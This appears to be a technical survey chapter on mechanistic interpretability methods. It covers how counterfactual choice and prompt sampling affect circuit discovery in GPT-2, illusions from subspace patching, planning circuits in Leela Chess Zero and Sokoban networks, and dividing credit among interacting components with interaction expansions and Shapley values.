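Noising and denoising can rank heads nearly the same way or very differently, depending on the counterfactual prompts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual swaps the names and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. On a subject–verb agreement task whose paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the greater-than task, whose prompts differ more, it was 0.513, falling to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. This fits their finding that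 interaction effects tend to be small when the two prompts are similar.

Both methods can miss the same heads, so their agreement on swapped names isn't enough reason to prefer that counterfactual. With swapped names, noising leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, yet one of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the counterfactual uses three unrelated names. This is probably because swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence leaves the repeated name in the same position. Heads that signal this position would then have nearly the same output on both prompts, so patching them would change little. Using three unrelated names reveals these heads under noising, but noising then ranks the name movers too low, and denoising still ranks the heads that detect the repeated name too low.

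Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that when two counterfactuals give different results, the model's behavior alone doesn't show whether they reveal different mechanisms or merely leave different things unchanged.

Some researchers create counterfactuals by adding random noise to the token vectors, and they must choose how much to add. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at about 0.2.

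### New prompt formats

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit using sentences in which only one name repeats. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested it on sentences that break this pattern. In one format, the words "Mary was happy" come between the two halves of the usual sentence, so both names occur twice. Another format mentions Mary a third time. A model that discarded repeated names would have no name left to output.

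| Times "Mary" occurs | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The full model still prefers "Mary" on the new formats, but less strongly, while the circuit's preference hardly weakens because of how the test isolates it. The published circuit includes paths from the second "John" to the duplicate token heads but none from the second "Mary", because "Mary" never repeats in the original sentences. The test replaces signals on all other paths with averages, so these heads receive information about only one of the two repeated names. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John", which helps the name movers avoid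 the wrong answer.

The list of heads was much more stable than the score. When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new formats, they found the same 26 heads and no others with a large enough effect to add. Restoring 10 connections from the second "Mary" brought faithfulness to 77%, and restoring 20 when there was also a third brought it to 79%. The evidence covers one model and two closely related formats, so it doesn't show that the same heads would matter in a very different kind of sentence.

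Even within one format, the average combines two cases. When "Mary" occurs twice, the full model's logit difference is 2.83 if "Mary" comes first and 1.20 if "John" does. The expanded circuit achieves 88% of the model's logit difference in the first case and 77% in the second. Head 2.2, a previous token head that attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first, may be part of the explanation.

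### Another sample of prompts

Different samples of prompts in the same format can produce different circuits. Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

They then found circuits with gradient-based methods for many versions of each dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both, divided by the number in at least one. For two circuits of 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.561 means they share about 72. The table gives averages over three models and up to three tasks.

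| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling gives the least stable circuits, which is odd because a newly generated dataset has sampling noise too. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than individual connections, but that doesn't obviously explain the difference. The comparison with paraphrasing is also uneven, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts.

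Variation between prompts is only part of the problem. If the standard deviation is half of the average, the standard error over 100 prompts is 5% of the average. But a circuit-finding method then uses a cutoff to choose which connections to keep, so a slight change in a score near the cutoff can add or remove a connection. Many of the circuits were also inaccurate, and more accurate ones might be more stable. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections, and their predictions differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts.

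The way of combining prompts can matter as much as the sample. On the greater-than task in the same model, mean ablation gave a circuit of 28 connections. Using counterfactual values instead gave 16, all among the original 28. Ranking connections by their median effect rather than their summed effect then gave 10, only three of which were among the 28. Each circuit's answers differed from the model's on about a fifth of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

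### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits with few connections in common may still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains a series of tokens such as A B C D, then unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model should continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

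Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 depending on the model. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. The difference is statistically reliable and could suggest that the model processes rare and common words differently.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether connections found in only one band do something specific to that band by adding them to the connections that appeared in all five conditions. On average, the added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests that their effect is mostly not specific to it. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap to the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest.

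Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the prompts from the other runs. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC finds one of many interchangeable circuits. The share assigned to a single connection may therefore vary more between runs than the performance of the whole circuit does.

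Their tests can detect a real difference in mechanism. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those on the copying task. But the tests did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

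In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, while circuits found on more common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. On subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

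### States that no real input produces

A patch combines signals from two inputs, so it can put a network into a state that no single input would produce. This may be why Shi and colleagues did more damage by replacing only the IOI circuit's signals than by replacing every signal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they patched whole heads. Patching all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while patching only the circuit's 26 lowered it by 4.75. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is intact, but push it toward the wrong name when their signals conflict with the circuit's.

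The problem can be harder to notice when researchers patch only one direction in a component's activations, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in the intended way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how the result can mislead. In their example, a network with three hidden units copies its input x to the output:

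hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal passes through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Patching an equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works by activating h₂, which is never active on real inputs, even though the result seems to show where the network stores its input.

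Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in an IOI sentence. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which contributes little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference, so a patch that usually reverses the model's preference scores above 100%.

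| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that has no effect through the block's output weights. For the residual stream direction, it is the part that has no effect on the name movers' queries. Removing the disconnected part makes little difference in the residual stream but eliminates most of the effect in the MLP block. DAS found an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random numbers, so its success doesn't show that the block has learned anything about the order of the names.

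Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, dispute calling this an illusion in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same test to h₃, the unit that actually carries the signal in the three-unit network. After they remove the disconnected part of h₃, patching the rest from input 5 into input 1 raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original effect. By the same calculation, the misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ keeps 40%. If the remaining direction is rescaled to unit length, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiments, both keep 100%. Either way, the test fails to identify the misleading direction in this network.

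Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name on at most 4.2% of prompts, and interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of nearly 50% is large for one component, because several components usually carry the same signal and three such effects together would change the answer.

Neither argument makes 46.7% a good estimate of the MLP block's share. One direction can have a much larger effect than the whole block only if the rest of the block counteracts it. The block might contain two signals about name order that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues doubt that this happens as often as DAS finds such directions. The result with random weights supports their view. The 46.7% measures how far a researcher can change the output through this block, which may have little to do with what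 the block does on real prompts.

Unnatural states do not always invalidate a result. Even patching h₃ alone gives the hidden units the values (1, 0, 5), which no input produces, but this is harmless because h₁ doesn't affect the output. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are common, and reports departures from the natural range with three common intervention methods, including a version of DAS. For example, if a component's two outputs always lie within a circle, combining the horizontal value of the rightmost point with the vertical value of the top point gives a point outside the circle, 1.41 radii from the center.

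They also built a small network in which such a departure matters. The network sums the activity of three units and chooses class A if the total is positive. Adding the average difference between class A and class B to a class B state changes the answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire total comes from a unit that is inactive on every real input. In an extended version of the network, the same patch can produce a third class in a context where no real input would, and a researcher who tested only other contexts would not notice.

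Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched state to the nearest blend of real class A states. In their example, the answer then no longer changes, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the change. However, an equal blend of the two real class A states also gives a total of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A either. A blend of natural states can itself be unnatural, as in mean ablation.

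Their main remedy is to add a penalty to DAS training that keeps each patched state close to the average of real states that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce. In a synthetic test, training with a version of this penalty alone reduced the distance between patched and real states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still worked more than 99% of the time. Directions learned this way also transferred better to new classes. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the distance without making the patches less accurate.

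A smaller distance between patched states and real ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. They recommend that researchers report this distance and repeat each intervention in a variety of contexts.

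## Planning circuits in chess and Sokoban networks

The planner in the toy network is invented, but researchers have found components that seem to plan in networks trained to play chess and Sokoban. In both games, a researcher can work out the right plan independently, look for it inside the network, and test whether the network uses it to choose moves.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally pairs its network with a search program that tries out possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the search program. This network assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass, so any look-ahead must take place inside it. A bot that plays with a slightly smaller policy network alone has reached a rating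 above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads each. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and scores a move using only the final vectors at the move's starting and landing squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on their landing squares.

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which rules of thumb would not be enough. They started with about 900,000 puzzles that had a single winning move, then discarded those that a much weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count a move by either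 side as one move, so the rook move is the third move and h4 is the third-move square.

Their main experiment was a form of noising. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move in Leela's estimation but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and recorded the change in the winning move's log odds:

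log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the third-move square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first-move square and the altered square, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered them by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

Two further experiments traced how the network uses this information. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) often reads from the third-move square and writes to the first-move square, where the network scores the immediate move. Jenner and colleagues set the attention weight of that link to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5; a fall of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

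Other heads attend along the paths that a knight, bishop or rook can take. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third move and stopped these heads from carrying information out of the third-move square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

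Puzzle selection affects these numbers. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. Most of the effects are much weaker in the other 17%, where cutting the L12H12 link matters less than cutting the head's other links. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not test ordinary positions.

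Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines of play. Patching the fifth-move square had a clear effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when the fourth move recaptured on the third-move square, but barely visible when the fourth and fifth moves shared a square. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) identified its square only slightly better than a probe of a random network. Head L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and head L12H17 mattered more when it did not. A researcher who removed only L12H12 would therefore underestimate look-ahead in some positions.

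Cruz also collected 609 puzzles in which Leela assigned about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This suggests that the network evaluates more than one continuation, although Cruz says the experiments can't show whether it is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Forgotten puzzles

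These studies tested look-ahead mainly on puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. To find the network's move at layer 10, for example, they set the output of every later attention and MLP block to zero and computed the move from what remained.

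Leela often ranked the right move first at an intermediate layer but a different move first at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles, using selection rules much like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to find the rest of the solution after being given the right first move.

An intermediate layer might produce the right move by luck, since the network has more than a dozen chances on each puzzle. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third-move square again had an unusually large effect. Cutting the L12H12 link again lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

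They also tested whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still on top at the second-to-last layer, and counted how often a cut removed it from the top:

| Links cut | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
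| The most-attended other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The most-attended other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The increase from 29.9% to 44.4% shows that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12. Information about the third move can also travel by other routes, so Sandmann and colleagues treat both numbers as lower bounds. But the right move was often only narrowly ahead at this layer, with a median probability of 39%, and even irrelevant cuts sometimes displaced it from first place.

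### What overrides the right move

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still leads after the last attention block, so the final MLP block must be what displaces it. The solutions are mostly aggressive: 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favor safe play, and measured this with

preference at a layer = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

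The sum runs over all legal moves m. π(m) is the probability that the layer's readout gives to move m, and c is a score for some property of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. The scores come from an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine. Early and middle layers tended to favor moves that create threats, while the last layers increasingly favored moves that protect the king or reduce the opponent's threats.

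To test whether this preference causes the override, they weakened it. They found the direction in the residual stream that most increases the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the stream the opposite way at the second-to-last layer, by half the stream's typical length. They chose this setting on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, Leela recovered 71.7%.

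That is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but it doesn't mean that the preference causes 71.7% of the failures. In the general set, the same push solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers that the network had already found. Also, the first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, so any push toward such moves should help.

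Sandmann and colleagues checked for this by comparing 31 properties of a position. Properties that tracked these types of move more closely tended to work better for steering, but the opponent's threats worked better than this tendency predicted. Steering at layer 2 instead recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the readouts of intermediate layers changed little, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the last layer. How that layer produces a preference for safety remains unknown.

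On solved puzzles, the second-to-last layer ranks the right move first only 76.7% of the time, and the final layer corrects the rest, so the final layer is not simply defective. The training objective also favored the right move on the forgotten puzzles. Leela's policy network learns to match the moves that its search program visits most, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the right move. They think the override comes from a learned tendency that works well in most games but also affects rare positions where it doesn't.

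One reason to worry about a planner with a small share of control was that it might take control in unfamiliar positions, where heuristics fail. In the forgotten puzzles, the heuristics fail but still determine the network's move. The complete Leela engine, whose search program examines up to 2,048 positions, plays the right move in 99.1% of these puzzles. The full system can therefore play the move found by the network's look-ahead even when heuristics override that look-ahead inside the network.

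### Affecting a move and deciding it

A component affects a move if changing the component changes the move's score, and it decides the move if the network would have made a different one without it. Suppose the toy network's planner P adds 6 points to one move and the rules R add 7 to another, so the network makes R's move. Removing P lowers the score of P's move from 6 to 0, which gives P a removal share of 100% for that score, but the network still makes R's move.

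Similarly, in one forgotten puzzle where Leela could force checkmate in two, cutting the L12H12 link reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Its log odds fell by 1.79, a drop almost as large as the average effect of patching the third-move square in solved puzzles. But Leela would not have played the move with or without the link.

A large effect on the log odds of the right move doesn't show that a circuit decides Leela's move in solved puzzles either. Leela's median probability for the right move was 79.5% in the 23,601 solved puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 from there would leave the probability at 46%, and the move would still be Leela's top choice unless a single other move took nearly all the remaining probability. Jenner and colleagues report changes in log odds, not changes in the top move. Measuring a circuit's effect on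 decisions requires counting how often the top move changes, as Sandmann and colleagues did at the second-to-last layer.

A small effect can still determine the choice when two moves are nearly tied. Cruz reports that in the puzzles with two good first moves, corrupting the squares of one line often led Leela to pick the other. How often look-ahead decides a move therefore depends on both the strength of its signal and how close the alternatives are.

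### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

The chess experiments mostly damaged information about a plan. A stronger test is to insert a different plan and see whether the network carries it out. Researchers have done this in Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. The network runs through its three layers three times before each action, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for each square. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works.

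Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from these numbers the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was one of four directions, or "never" for squares where this would not happen again. Together the outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for the first few steps, which gave the network more time to compute.

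To change the network's plan, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long route to the same goal. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

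| Layer edited | Player's route rewritten | Random control | Box's route rewritten | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control success rates were high for vectors with no meaning, and they varied greatly between random draws. One explanation is that these levels offer only two sensible routes, so anything that disrupts the short one can send the player along the long one. That can't account for the whole result, because the real vectors succeeded much more often, and in the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded by the probe changed to the long route after the intervention.

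The levels were also simple, and Bush and colleagues repeated part of the edit at every step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on a network of the same design. They used difficult levels from a standard collection, edited the plan only at the square that the player or box currently occupied, and counted how often the next action followed the edit.

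| Part of the plan | Accuracy of the probe (F1 score) | Action follows the edit | At least one of three edits works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |

The middle column averages over the three directions that differ from the original plan. Taufeeque and colleagues added the last column because the network seemed to resist edits that would trap a box against a wall. But three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time, so the 82.5% is not evidence for that explanation. For the player's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, which is also close to the measured figure.

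The second row shows that a probe can predict behavior fairly well from information that has little control over it. The network may work out the player's steps from the planned box movements, in which case editing the steps alone would change little. But in the levels that Bush and colleagues built, editing the player's route was the more successful intervention. The two studies differ in their networks, level difficulty, number of squares edited and definition of success, and it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting results.

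Control through the plan was also often temporary. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. They suggest that editing a single square leaves contradictory information on the other squares.

### How often a plan decides the action

The experiments in the two games support different claims:

| Claim | Leela | Sokoban networks |
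|---|---|---|
| The plan affects the scores or actions | Shown for solved and forgotten puzzles | Shown |
| The plan decides the action | Shown for some near-ties; false for forgotten puzzles | Not measured in normal play |
| Rewriting the plan redirects the action | Not tested | Shown in most of the simple levels and for about half of box edits in hard ones |

Redirecting an action is stronger evidence of control than lowering a move's score, but it doesn't show that the plan normally determines the action. An edit can make a signal stronger than it ever is in ordinary play. The plan and the heuristics may also favor the same action most of the time, in which case removing the plan would rarely change the action. Sandmann and colleagues also redirected Leela's moves, but they did it by changing its preference for safety, not its plan.

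None of these five studies measured how often the planning components decide the network's action in ordinary play. A researcher could sample positions from normal games, disable look-ahead in each, and count how often the network chose a different move. Disabling only look-ahead would be difficult because Leela has several heads that carry information about future moves, some of which compensate when others are disabled. The heads that follow a rook's or knight's path probably have simpler uses too. The count would underestimate the effect of look-ahead if too few heads were disabled, but disabling too many would damage the network's heuristics.

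Studies of Sokoban networks differ on whether search produces the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans and selecting the one with the best predicted outcome. They found strong evidence of a plan but no sign that the network compares the values of competing plans, although they have low confidence that it doesn't. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, describe routes that grow forward from boxes and backward from targets and change when blocked, which they interpret as search. Later work by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describes the planning mechanism in more detail. The success rates can't show how much of the control belongs to search, because rewriting the plan would redirect the player just as well if heuristics had produced some of it.

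## Dividing credit among components that interact

Disabling look-ahead in Leela would mean removing several attention heads at once, and the joint effect can't be inferred from the effects of removing each head alone. The toy network of rules R, planner P and backup B loses 1 point when P is removed, none when B is removed, and 6 when both are removed. Any division of credit between P and B therefore has to specify how to allocate the 5 additional points lost only when both are removed.

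### Expanding a joint effect

Let L(M) be the points lost when a researcher removes every component in a set M. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show for patching, and Gong and colleagues for ablation, that a joint loss always splits into one term for each subset of the removed components:

L(M) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of M

I(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |A|) L(A) over all subsets A of T

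Here |T| is the number of components in T. For a single component, I is its ordinary removal effect. For a pair, it is the joint loss minus the two separate losses, so I(P, B) = 6 − 1 − 0 = 5. For three components, it is the joint loss minus the three single terms and the three pairwise terms. R doesn't interact with anything in the toy network, so the loss from removing all three components is 4 + 1 + 0 + 5 = 10.

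A positive interaction means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as with backups. A negative one means that each matters less, as when one component relies on the other's output. (The same 5 points had a minus sign under activation patching because that calculation adds components to an empty network instead of removing them from an intact one.)

Both kinds of interaction occur in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a head that gives it information about the repeated name. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503. The S-inhibition heads have positive interactions with the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference less when the S-inhibition heads are patched. For example, patching S-inhibition head 8.6 halves head 10.7's reduction of the logit difference, from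 1.25 to 0.62.

The number of terms soon becomes unmanageable, since a set of 26 heads has 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and about 67 million terms in all. Gong and colleagues prove that when a set of components is removed, the change in another component's effect equals the sum of all the interactions linking that component to the set. A backup head has seven such interactions with the three name movers. Finding their total takes four runs of the network, while finding each one separately would take 16.

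Interactions among three components can matter too. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Ablating two features together had 74% as much effect on later features as the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the figure was 59%. Ablating the third feature after the other two made almost no difference.

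Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, but features that back each other up produce the opposite pattern, in which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their individual effects. The result is at least as consistent with features that depend on one another, or with a measure of damage that levels off. The one triple that mixed features from two biological processes gave a similar figure, 56%, which suggests the pattern isn't specific to features with a shared function.

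### The circuit and the heads around it

The same expansion works for groups of components. It accounts for the earlier finding that patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw this pattern on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Patching just the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44, so the separate effects of the two groups add up to 6.19. With an interaction of −2.52, the terms match the total apart from rounding:

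4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 ≈ 3.68

The circuit's share of this total depends on the order of patching. Patching the circuit first lowers the logit difference by 4.75 points, or 129% of the 3.68-point total, and patching the remaining heads then raises it by 1.08. Patching the other heads first lowers it by 1.44 points, and patching the circuit then lowers it by the remaining 2.24, or 61% of the total.

### The Shapley value

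One way to avoid favoring an order is to average over all of them. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed this as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let v(S) be the score when only the components in S are present. The Shapley value of component i is

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S is the set of components that come before i in the order. In half of the orders of the toy network, P comes before B and adds 6 points. In the other half, it comes after B and adds 1. P's Shapley value is therefore 3.5. B adds 5 points if it comes before P and nothing if it comes after, which gives 2.5, and R always adds 4.

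The Shapley value is the only division that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The values add up to the whole score (less the score of the empty network, if that isn't zero).
- A component that never changes the score, whatever else is present, gets nothing.
- Two components that are interchangeable in every subset get the same amount.
- If the score is the sum of two measures, such as accuracy on two test questions, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two.

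Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, gives an equivalent rule that splits every interaction equally among its members. Starting from the removal effects, P gets 1 + 5/2 and B gets 0 + 5/2. Integrated gradients gave the same values for the toy network because it also splits interactions equally when the score has this form. That need not hold in a real network, where the response to a half-active component can be quite different.

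| How the researcher measures P | Points | P's share |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the intact network | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10% |
| Run it alone | 6 − 0 = 6 | 60% |
| Remove it once the backup is gone | 10 − 4 = 6 | 60% |
| Shapley value | (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5 | 35% |

If the IOI circuit and the other 118 heads count as two components, the Shapley value gives the circuit about 95% of the heads' total effect and the other heads about 5%. The 95% is the average of 129% and 61%, and no single experiment on the circuit produces it.

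### Shapley values in practice

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. Damaging one part of a brain often has little visible effect. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements at once. They applied it to a model of the neurons that control swimming in lampreys and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

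An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which takes 2ⁿ experiments for n components. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, had data on only 31 of the 256 ways to destroy eight pairs of sensory neurons in a roundworm. They trained a statistical model to predict the rest, and it explained 65% to 80% of the variation in held-out measurements. The ASE pair contributed most to finding each of the four chemicals they analyzed. Another pair, ASH, made a negative contribution, which fits other evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxins.

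Artificial networks have far more components, but experiments on them take little enough compute that researchers can sample removal orders. A researcher draws a random order, removes the components one by one, and records each change in the score. One pass gives a measurement for every component. P's contribution in the toy network is either 6 or 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so 100 random orders would estimate its value with a standard error of about 0.25.

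Ghorbani and Zou (2020, *Neuron Shapley*) made sampling practical for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (a filter is a unit that detects one pattern across an image). They stop each pass once the network has lost so many filters that it no longer works, and assume that the remaining removals would change nothing. They also concentrate sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a smaller network, each shortcut reduced computation roughly tenfold, and focusing on uncertain filters gave estimates close to those from ordinary sampling.

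A few filters were critical. Mean ablation of the 10 with the highest values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters had no effect. This shows that the network depends on these filters, but not that they steer it toward particular answers. The same caution applied to super weights. Ghorbani and Zou found better evidence of a specific role when they ranked filters by their value for recognizing one class, such as zebras, after excluding those most important to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced recognition of that class without affecting overall accuracy.

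They also used negative values to repair a network that identified gender from photographs. Removing the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced test set raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

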